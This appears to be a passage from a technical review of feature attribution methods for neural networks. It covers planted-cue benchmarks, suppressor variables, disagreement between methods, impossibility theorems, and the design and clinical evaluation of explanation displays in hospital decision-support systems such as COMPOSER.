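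In the second row, the investigator has no images with the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the cue. Values of 0.35 and 0.37 mean that the maps differed, but two sound networks can also produce different maps, and the investigator wouldn't know from a difference alone to look for a tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Among people who weren't warned about possible cues, the median rating for defective classifiers was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heat maps, so the heat maps made them more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The medians were the same among people who were warned, but the effect of the heat maps was not statistically significant.

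Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity values are hard to interpret. In their test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row, while perfect maps scored 1. Instead, they trained a classifier to tell from a heat map whether the network behind it used a planted cue. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. For images from the cue's class that did not contain the cue, it was right at least 84% of the time.

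The heat maps therefore contain information about hidden cues that people often can't see. But the classifier learned from the heat maps of 70 networks with the cue and 70 without it, and an investigator who doesn't suspect a cue has no such examples.

False alarms may be the more serious problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had one, and in the third, no image did. The first network used the watermark. Its probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

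An attribution that exposes shortcuts should highlight the watermark mainly for the first network. But all five methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance for all three networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

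Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mostly to conspicuous parts of an image. Some methods, including one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, assigned the watermark less importance when the researchers gave high values to dark pixels instead of bright ones. DeepLIFT was not tested, but it may share this weakness because it also multiplies by the difference from the reference. Some of the attribution could still be faithful, because watermarks did affect the network trained without them, making it slightly less accurate when half the test images had them. But a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that the network learned to use it as a shortcut.

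### Suppressor variables

A network can also use a feature that has no relation to the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The model has to find s, which is unrelated to d. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. x₂ is called a suppressor because it removes unwanted variation from x₁.

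*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a model needs age to correct for that effect. Let s be the rise in blood pressure caused by the disease, x₁ the measured pressure and x₂ the normal pressure for the patient's age. The reference is a healthy patient for whom x₁ and x₂ are both 120.

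| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, average age | 140 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Ill, younger | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Healthy, older | 140 | 140 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Since the model is linear, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and deletion all give these contributions. For the younger patient, they attribute the whole prediction to x₂, although x₂ alone gives no information about the disease. A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In a noisier example by Haufe and colleagues, the best weight on the second feature is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on the first, where the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, the ratio is −1.6.

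Haufe and colleagues consider such attributions misleading because people take a high score to mean that a feature is informative. A doctor might look for a link between age and the disease, or an auditor might accuse a hiring model of favouring one sex when it was removing the effect of sex from another variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the label, so giving x₂ any importance counts as an error. However, this definition can exclude features that a model needs. If a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each is active half the time independently of the other, neither gene alone is related to the disease, but a model needs both to predict it.

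Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, hold instead that an explanation should identify the features that influence the model's prediction, rather than those that determine the label. If x₂ falls from 120 to 100 while x₁ stays the same, the output rises by 20, so leaving x₂ out of the explanation would misdescribe the model. In a real patient, however, a different age would change both values and leave the output unchanged.

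The score for x₂ is therefore correct for a developer who asks which inputs the model needs but misleading for a doctor who asks which measurements indicate the disease. Removal tests can't reveal this difference, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse and the tests therefore count a high score for it as faithful.

### Human annotations and localisation scores

Many studies of real photographs use a person's annotation as the correct answer, such as a rectangle drawn around the object (a bounding box). A localisation score measures how well the attribution matches this region. One such score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region, as in the EEG study. Another is relevance rank accuracy, which takes as many top-ranked features as the region contains and calculates the fraction that lie inside it. If four features have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the region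 consists of the first and third, the share is 0.6 and the rank accuracy is 0.5.

When heat maps are compared with human annotations, both scores measure plausibility. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a network may recognise a bird partly by the sky behind it. A faithful heat map would then lose points for highlighting the sky. A program that always highlighted the most prominent object would score well without using the network. Experts can also reject a correct explanation because the network has found a pattern they don't know about.

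*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't predict the shape, so highlighting it is an error. But a network might tell a square from a circle by one corner, so a faithful heat map need not cover the whole shape.

### From simulated data to real data

Recent benchmarks extend these tests to other kinds of data. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that inserts a pattern into a time series, records its position and computes localisation scores. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 features, most of them noise. Its simplest test calculates the correct contributions from the formula that produced the labels. The network in that test was 92.1% accurate, so it may have learned a slightly different formula, and an attribution that described the network accurately could then score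 lower. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing synthetic data with handcrafted models whose workings are known exactly, but such models may behave differently from trained ones.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained model and measure what it uses. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose beaks, wings and other parts can be removed without leaving a hole in the image, and extend the approach to tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations on all three kinds of data. But they define a part's true importance as the fall in the output when that part alone is missing, which is the formula for occlusion. In the alarm network from the first section, this definition would give both abnormal values a true importance of zero.

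Simulations also leave out much of what makes real data difficult. The artificial EEG lacked many of the artefacts found in real recordings, and *AttributionLab* (2023), which also uses synthetic data, concedes that its settings "may appear primitive" next to real ones. It defends them as a laboratory check before a method goes into use. Haufe and colleagues likewise regard such benchmarks as only partial validation, though useful for exposing failures. If a method misses the only informative feature in a simple image, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated one, but finding that feature does not show that the method will work on harder images.

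Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" that narrows the gap. A hospital could add a tag to copies of its own X-rays, reassign the labels at random, and train the same type of network it plans to use. If DeepLIFT doesn't highlight the tag, the hospital shouldn't rely on it to find real shortcuts. The hospital should also run DeepLIFT on tagged test images with a network that never learned to use the tag. If it highlights the tag there too, the highlighting doesn't show whether a network uses the tag.

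## What to do when attribution methods disagree

When a hospital explains a real prediction, it has no planted cue to check the attribution against, and two methods may give different attributions. Sometimes both are correct answers to different questions. In other cases, the difference reveals a mistake in the computation.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the attribution values could not be compared between methods.

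The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose a lender's model uses five features, and two methods rank them by the size of their contributions, with these signs:

- Method A: debt (+), income (−), age (+), savings (−), job (+)
- Method B: debt (+), income (+), savings (−), job (+), age (+)

| Measure | What it calculates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top four features that appear in both top fours | 0.75 |
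| Rank agreement | The same, counting only features in the same position | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | The same, counting only features with the same sign | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same position and sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings of all five features | 0.70 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.80 |

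Krishna and colleagues consider disagreement non-trivial when the rank correlation is below 0.5 or another measure is below 0.75. By that standard, these two methods disagree on three of the six measures.

The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets:

- For a neural network that predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants.
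- Disagreement was sometimes stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.
- For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

The text model was an LSTM and the image model a ResNet-18, so the figures may not apply to current networks.

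In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, saw pairs of explanations that the researchers had selected for strong disagreement. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7%. Their reasons were mainly the method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons is evidence that the chosen explanation describes the network better. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and only two measured faithfulness.

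### Why correct attributions can differ

On the tabular data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. This is expected, because gradients and SmoothGrad measure the effect of a small change in the input, while the other two estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

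Krishna and colleagues also describe a theory by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, in which each of these methods approximates the model with a straight-line function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure the error of the approximation. Suppose a risk score depends on one laboratory value x, and rises until x reaches 7.5 and then falls:

f(x) = x − 2 · max(0, x − 7.5)

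A patient has a value of 10 and the reference is 0.

| Method | Range of x | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Very close to 10 | −1 |
| Straight line fitted by least squares, similar to LIME | 5 to 15 | −0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, divided by the distance from the reference | 0 to 10 | +0.5 |

All three slopes are correct, although they don't all have the same sign. Averaging them would give a number that describes none of the three ranges. Han and colleagues advise choosing the method that best approximates the model over the range that matters to the user. For a doctor who wants to know the effect of lowering the value slightly, that method is the gradient.

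Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to five choices: the reference, the meaning of an absent feature, the path, the neighbourhood, and the rule for passing contributions back through the network. They conclude that we can learn about the model by comparing two methods only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

When attribution methods differ in several ways, an analyst can find out which difference matters by changing one at a time. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) did this in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* for variants of integrated gradients that use an image generator to produce a curved path and replace the black reference with noise. Straightening the path while keeping its endpoints made the attributions as good or better, so the curved path didn't explain the reported gains. A straight path with a single random-noise reference did at least as well as the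 generators. With fixed endpoints, the choice of path matters only if the features interact.

### When disagreement reveals an error

Two packages that apply the same rule to the same network, output and reference must give the same attributions, apart from rounding. If they don't, one of them is wrong or has a hidden setting. Gradient times input and the ε-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation must also agree on a ReLU network. For sampling methods such as KernelSHAP, the analyst can repeat the computation with new random samples. If the feature ranking changes, there are too few samples to support it.

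Retraining can also change an attribution even when the attribution method makes no error. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of strongly correlated features cannot be faithful, stable and complete (placing every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose two blood tests carry almost the same information, and a network relies on the first test after one training run but on the second after another. A faithful ranking must then change between runs, so it cannot be stable. Allowing the two tests to tie removes the conflict. A hospital that retrains its model should therefore not take a change in the tests' order as evidence that the disease has changed.

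Agreement doesn't prove that an attribution is right either. In the previous section's watermark experiment, all five methods highlighted the watermark even for networks that had not learned it as a shortcut. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree more. Such training changes the network being explained, and the methods could still agree on a misleading attribution.

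### What complete attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model responds near the input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature has any effect there at all. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the interventional form of SHAP. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

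Each of the three models below has one feature, with a reference value of 0 and an input value of 10. The second model is the risk score from the earlier example.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 10 | Output at 11 | Contribution of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 5) | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| x − 2 · max(0, x − 7.5) | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| min(x, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every complete method must give x a contribution of 5 in all three models, because x is the only feature and the output rises from 0 to 5. Increasing x to 11 raises the output in one model, lowers it in another and leaves it unchanged in the third, so the user can't tell from the contribution which will happen. DeepLIFT, which Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss, also satisfies completeness and gives 5 here.

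Two models can also give the same outputs near an input but get different attributions. The models x − 5 and max(0, x − 5) are equal whenever x is above 5. At the reference, x = 0, the first outputs −5 and the second outputs 0, so the contribution of x at x = 10 is 10 for the first model and 5 for the second.

The theorem extends this to networks with many features. It considers any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as a rising and a falling output. Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of recognising each kind. The theorem states that

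specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The result requires a reference outside the neighbourhood and a class of models that can represent piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether the attributions showed which direction of change was better and which features had unusually large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. However, the image tests used single pixels, and users more often ask about whole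 regions.

Sarpong and Commey wrongly cite the theorem as proof that attribution methods must disagree. In the table, all complete methods agree on a contribution of 5, but readers can't infer the effect of raising x from it. The contribution correctly measures the change from the reference, so the theorem doesn't make such attributions false.

There are still several ways to answer the user's question. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the model on the changed input. One extra run, at x = 11, is enough to distinguish the three models in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect a small effect of ten features with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed grows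 exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for specific questions about a few of them.

### Evaluation metrics disagree too

Measuring faithfulness may not settle a disagreement between attribution methods, because faithfulness metrics also conflict. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines the same problem in classifiers for tabular data.

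Part of the conflict comes from the metrics. Yeh and colleagues derived a formula for the attribution with the lowest possible error on the infidelity metric, given how the tester changes the input. The tester's choice of changes therefore determines which attribution scores best, as it did with the alarm network.

The metrics sometimes agree. Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on nine metrics, using three image datasets and two types of classifier. Their own method, which averages integrated gradients over random-noise references, came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. This is stronger support than first place on a single metric, although an analyst who used only one of the other two would have chosen a different method. They also criticise a rival method that guides its paths with the same metric used to test it, which makes a high score on that metric weak evidence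 of faithfulness.

### From disagreement to a decision

An analyst can deal with a disagreement in five steps:

1. **Fix the question.** "What has raised this patient's risk since yesterday?" calls for contributions with yesterday's values as the reference. "Would lowering the heart rate lower the predicted risk?" calls for a new run of the model with a lower heart rate.
2. **Match the assumptions.** Use the same output, features, reference and treatment of absent features for every method. If the methods still disagree, change one choice at a time.
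3. **Check the computation.** Test completeness where the method should satisfy it, and increase the number of steps or samples until the result stops changing.
4. **Test the answer.** Choose a test that makes the change the question asks about, and choose it before seeing which method wins.
5. **Report the choices.** Include any disagreement that remains.

For the last step, Sarpong and Commey offer their ten-item checklist, which asks studies to state the assumptions behind an attribution and how they evaluated it. They also recommend several different metrics and a report of where these conflict. A hospital's record for the question about yesterday might look like this:

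| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Logit for deterioration within eight hours |
| Features | Single vital signs and laboratory values, in their original units |
| Reference | The same patient's values yesterday |
| Absent features | Replaced with yesterday's values, regardless of the other features |
| Method | Integrated gradients, straight path, 300 steps |
| Software | Package and version, with any custom layers |
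| Completeness error | 0.4% of the change in the logit |
| Test | Returned each value, and each pair of values, to yesterday's level and recorded the logit |
| Remaining disagreement | Shapley values put heart rate above lactate; integrated gradients put lactate first |

### How clinicians respond to conflicting explanations

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the prototype listed the three main factors according to each of two attribution methods. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, which the other method didn't list. For the other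 patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

Conflicting explanations didn't greatly concern the 14 participants as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, or that they would consider it alongside other information. Three said that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor wondered whether out-of-context information would make a decision less certain.

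Twelve participants linked their trust to how well the tool matched their own reasoning. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Like the data scientists who relied on intuition, the doctor was judging plausibility.

The interviews also leave out the most dangerous case, a false alert, because every alert in the scenarios was correct. A plausible explanation could make a false alert more convincing to a clinician at the bedside, who doesn't yet know whether it is correct. With only 14 participants and a desktop prototype, the study can't establish how often conflicting explanations would change decisions on a ward.

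## Building an explanation module into a decision support system

In a decision support system with explanations, a prediction model turns a patient's data into a score, an explanation module computes an attribution for that score, and a display presents both. Software computes, shortens and draws the attribution before a clinician sees it, and each of these steps affects what the clinician can learn from it. Developers rarely test the whole system with its users. For *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for usable clinical systems with explanations that clinicians had evaluated, and found 17 papers that met their criteria.

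### Design choices

The right time to compute an explanation depends on who needs it. McDermid and colleagues point out that regulators need explanations before a system goes into use, clinicians need them with the prediction, and accident investigators need them afterwards. Their DeepLIFT charts for two networks took one to two minutes on a modest computer, which is fast enough for a score that changes every hour. For later investigations, the system should store the input, the reference and the model version with each prediction. Otherwise an investigator may explain a retrained model instead of the one that made the prediction.

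The display usually shows only a few features. MyRiskSurgery, a tool in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues that predicts complications after surgery, shows the top three. Shortening the list breaks completeness, as in this made-up case:

| Feature | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|
| Lactate | +1.2 |
| Breathing rate | +0.8 |
| Heart rate | +0.5 |
| Temperature | −0.4 |
| Blood pressure | −0.3 |
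| Total | +1.8 |

The top three attributions add up to 2.5, which is more than the total, and they leave out all the evidence against the prediction. A fourth bar for "all other features", at −0.7, makes the bars add up to the total and shows the user that such evidence exists.

Signed bars show direction and size, so they suit tables of measurements. Heat maps suit scans and grids of measurements over time. A sentence such as "the risk is high because of lactate and breathing rate" is quick to read, but it leaves out how much each one contributed and can sound like a claim about what is making the patient ill. Long records may need a display that users can browse. *Deep learning model for personalized prediction of positive MRSA culture* uses integrated gradients to score every clinical event on every day for a model that predicts infection with an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. Clinicians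 can browse the scores by category and visit on an interactive dashboard. The paper warns that the scores explain one patient's prediction and shouldn't be used to infer risk factors for a population.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. If the contributions don't add up to the change in the output, the module should leave out the chart and tell the user why. The prediction may still be sound, so it can stay on the screen. An unfamiliar input is more serious because it makes the prediction doubtful too. The completeness check can't detect this problem, since the contributions can add up even for a record with a mistyped temperature.

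*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COMPOSER has a separate check for unusual cases. The check compares each new case with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, the system labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

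This happened in roughly 20% of hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. The researchers credit the check with much of the model's reduction in false alarms, but concede that it isn't obvious how a user should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score.

### Ventilator weaning

McDermid and colleagues trained the two ventilator networks from the first section on MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records, to predict whether a patient will be ready to come off the ventilator within the next hour. They used 1,839 admissions for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for testing. The networks' accuracies, 86.5% and 87.1%, differ by one or two patients if each test admission counts once. The networks were also nearly equal at ranking patients who were ready above those who weren't.

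DeepLIFT showed a clearer difference between the networks. Both relied heavily on a scale of how alert the patient is, but only the 87.1% network gave noticeable weight to age and gender. The 86.5% network gave more weight to treatment features, such as the ventilator's mode.

This doesn't show that the 86.5% network is less biased. McDermid and colleagues warn that making a model blind to protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and can increase it. For example, a healthy breath is shallower in a small woman than in a tall man, so a network that uses neither gender nor height could misclassify her normal breathing as weak and keep her on the ventilator too long. The chart would show zero for gender and a large contribution for depth of breath, which would look clinically sensible.

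Averaging over many patients can also produce a value near zero, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out. To find out whether a network treats men and women equally well, a regulator has to compare its error rates for the two groups. The attribution can suggest which groups to compare.

The charts in this example describe each network as a whole, which suits a regulator or developer. A clinician needs the feature contributions for one patient. McDermid and colleagues think that clinicians may also benefit from counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the prediction to change. They expect these to be most useful when the clinician has information that isn't in the model's inputs, such as a biopsy result.

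### An early warning system for acute illness

Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, built a system with separate prediction and explanation modules. It predicts sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury from the last 24 hours of a patient's record. They developed it on data from 163,050 hospital admissions in Denmark. Emergency doctors limited the input to 27 laboratory values and six vital signs so that clinicians and engineers could discuss the explanations more easily.

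The prediction module is a convolutional network for time series. Its probability of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it was 0.92 at the onset of sepsis and 0.80 twenty-four hours earlier.

The explanation module uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation called deep Taylor decomposition. It starts from the logit and, in the middle layers, passes relevance back only through positive weights:

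Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is its weight to neuron j if that weight is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one input adds 3 to a neuron and another subtracts 1, so that the neuron's value and its relevance are both 2. The simple rule assigns the inputs relevances of 3 and −1, while the positive rule assigns them 2 and 0. Lauritsen and colleagues chose the positive rule because it produces simpler explanations, in which a feature is either relevant or irrelevant. But a clinician can't see from these explanations which measurements were evidence against the illness.

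The display shows the ten most relevant measurements on a timeline. The size of each point represents its relevance, and its colour shows whether the value is unusually low or high compared with the whole dataset. For one patient with a sepsis risk of 76.2%, the top three were a high breathing rate, a high pulse and low albumin (a blood protein). The points for breathing rate and pulse grew towards the time of the prediction although the values hardly rose. The network therefore seems to give more weight to recent measurements, a pattern that a bar chart of averages would not have shown.

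It is unclear whether these explanations are faithful. Emergency doctors inspected them, but that tests whether they are plausible, and the developers had already refined the model with clinicians to make sure it learned some accepted medical relationships. Sixt and colleagues found that rules which pass back only positive shares tend to lose information from a network's later layers. The Danish network is much smaller than the ones they tested, so it may lose less, but finding out would require a weight test.

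An alternative that gives signed scores was available and would have taken little extra work. The network has only ReLUs and no biases, so the simple relevance rule would give the same signed scores as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and a zero reference, as Lauritsen and colleagues note.

### COMPOSER in routine care

COMPOSER went into use in two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health in December 2022. Every hour, it estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the score is above a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The alert lists the factors that contributed most to the score, and the nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already in progress, or that a doctor will be notified immediately.

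The published descriptions don't explain how the system computes these reasons. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, call them the "top features driving the recommendation" but don't name a method. Shashikumar and colleagues write that the network's design allows relevance scores and layer-wise relevance propagation, but don't specify which a live alert would use. A hospital that wants to adopt such a system should ask for the method, the reference and the results of any faithfulness tests, because a list of plausible features reveals none of these.

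A plausible explanation is a particularly weak sign here that an alert is correct. Earlier tests suggested that only about one alert in five would be correct at the chosen threshold. Many patients without sepsis also have a fast heart rate or a high temperature, so the reasons given for a false alert can look just as convincing as those for a correct one.

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. A statistical model that adjusted for factors such as age, other illnesses and season predicted that mortality would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, which gives an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points. More than half of that estimate comes from the predicted rise from 10.3% to 11.4%, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Mortality fell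 significantly at one hospital but not at the other. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4% without COMPOSER.

These results can't show whether the displayed features helped. The study wasn't randomised, and every alert included the features, so no group received the score alone. The hospitals also trained the nurses, gave them regular feedback and added a chat function for contacting doctors. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in over half of the alerts, but they might have done so without seeing the features. Measuring the effect of the features would require randomly hiding them in some alerts.

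*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a newer version of COMPOSER that is even harder to explain. It sends cases with uncertain scores to a language model, which helps weigh sepsis against conditions that resemble it. For these cases, an attribution for the original network explains only part of how the system reaches an alert.

### What clinicians ask for

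In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed participants a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to estimate the risk that heart failure will suddenly worsen. Each saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule with thresholds for two values. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first, mainly because it gave a quick overview.

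Even the bar chart confused several participants, who didn't understand its axis labels and units. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation resolved the confusion, but a plainer label, such as "raises or lowers the predicted risk", might have prevented it.

Participants also wanted to see normal ranges. These can conflict with the attribution if it uses a reference value outside the normal range or at a different point within it. In the hospital example from the second section, a heart rate of 90 is within the usual adult range but still raises the predicted risk if the reference is 60. The display should therefore show the reference next to the normal range, or users may think the positive bar is a mistake.

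Some clinicians cared more about trends than about single values. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately. An arrow beside each measurement would show how it has changed, but not how much the change affected the prediction. To show that effect, the module can use the patient's earlier values as the reference for the attribution.

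The counterfactual table caused more serious misunderstandings. Six participants initially read its three scenarios as a sequence over time. Others objected to impossible or risky suggestions, including a sodium level that one cardiologist called "incompatible with life". The same cardiologist worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt an unnecessary transfusion. Still, eight participants wanted a combination of explanations, and one suggested showing the bar chart by default with the counterfactuals a click away. This would keep routine use fast, but the counterfactuals would first need limits that exclude impossible values and changes that no treatment can safely produce.

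The best display also depends on the user's specialty. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian clinicians to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP bars in 72% of cases, while emergency doctors preferred them in 44% and a decision tree in 36%. One of the emergency doctors said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors use in their thinking. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the task averaged 17 seconds on the bars and over 30 on the tree.

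A display can be quick to read and popular but still unsafe. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. It's unclear how much the explanations contributed, because nobody judged the cases without explanations and the wrong predictions seemed to involve harder cases.

A clear display is also of little use if its readers can't judge the features. A European team is developing a network that detects early cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and fat, in scans of lung cancer patients. Interviewers showed 13 clinicians from Austria, Italy and Germany a mock-up for an imaginary patient, with SHAP percentages for features such as the size of particular muscles and the amount of fat in the torso. Seven said they were familiar with the features, but some of them knew little more than the names. Ten said they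 couldn't use the explanation to judge whether the prediction was valid. Only two felt able to, both specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans.

The doctors who couldn't use the explanation were therefore the ones who treat the patients and would have to explain the result to them. One nuclear medicine specialist added that colleagues mostly read only the conclusion of a scan report, so they might not see details passed on in the report either. The sample was small and the tool unfinished, but better labels alone wouldn't solve this problem. Before choosing the model's features, developers need to decide who will check its predictions. Otherwise, they need to add a layer that translates scan measurements into terms the treating doctor uses.

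### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which often include clinical software. According to Haas and colleagues, these requirements cover transparency, interpretability and human oversight, so that users can interpret the output correctly and intervene when necessary. The Act doesn't prescribe feature attribution or any other particular method. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. McDermid and colleagues interpret data protection law as also requiring an explanation for a person who challenges an automated prediction about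 them. Haas and colleagues note that developers of medical software generally need certification before they can test a system in live care, but certification requires evidence of transparency that would be best collected in live use.

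## Measuring trust and reliance

Developers often add explanations to a decision support system hoping that users will trust it more, but more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call trust in a trustworthy system warranted and trust in an untrustworthy one unwarranted. Distrust can also be warranted. If a sepsis model does badly on patients with kidney disease, an explanation that makes doctors doubt its predictions for those patients is useful.

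A researcher can check whether trust in a system is deserved by comparing users' beliefs about its performance with its actual performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) does this by asking lay users of a skin cancer system to estimate how accurate its predictions are. Suppose users think a system is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 80%. An explanation that raises their estimate to 95% increases their trust but makes their judgement of the system less accurate.

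Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so researchers measure trust by asking users and reliance by observing what they do. The two are only loosely related. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more often, but trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance.

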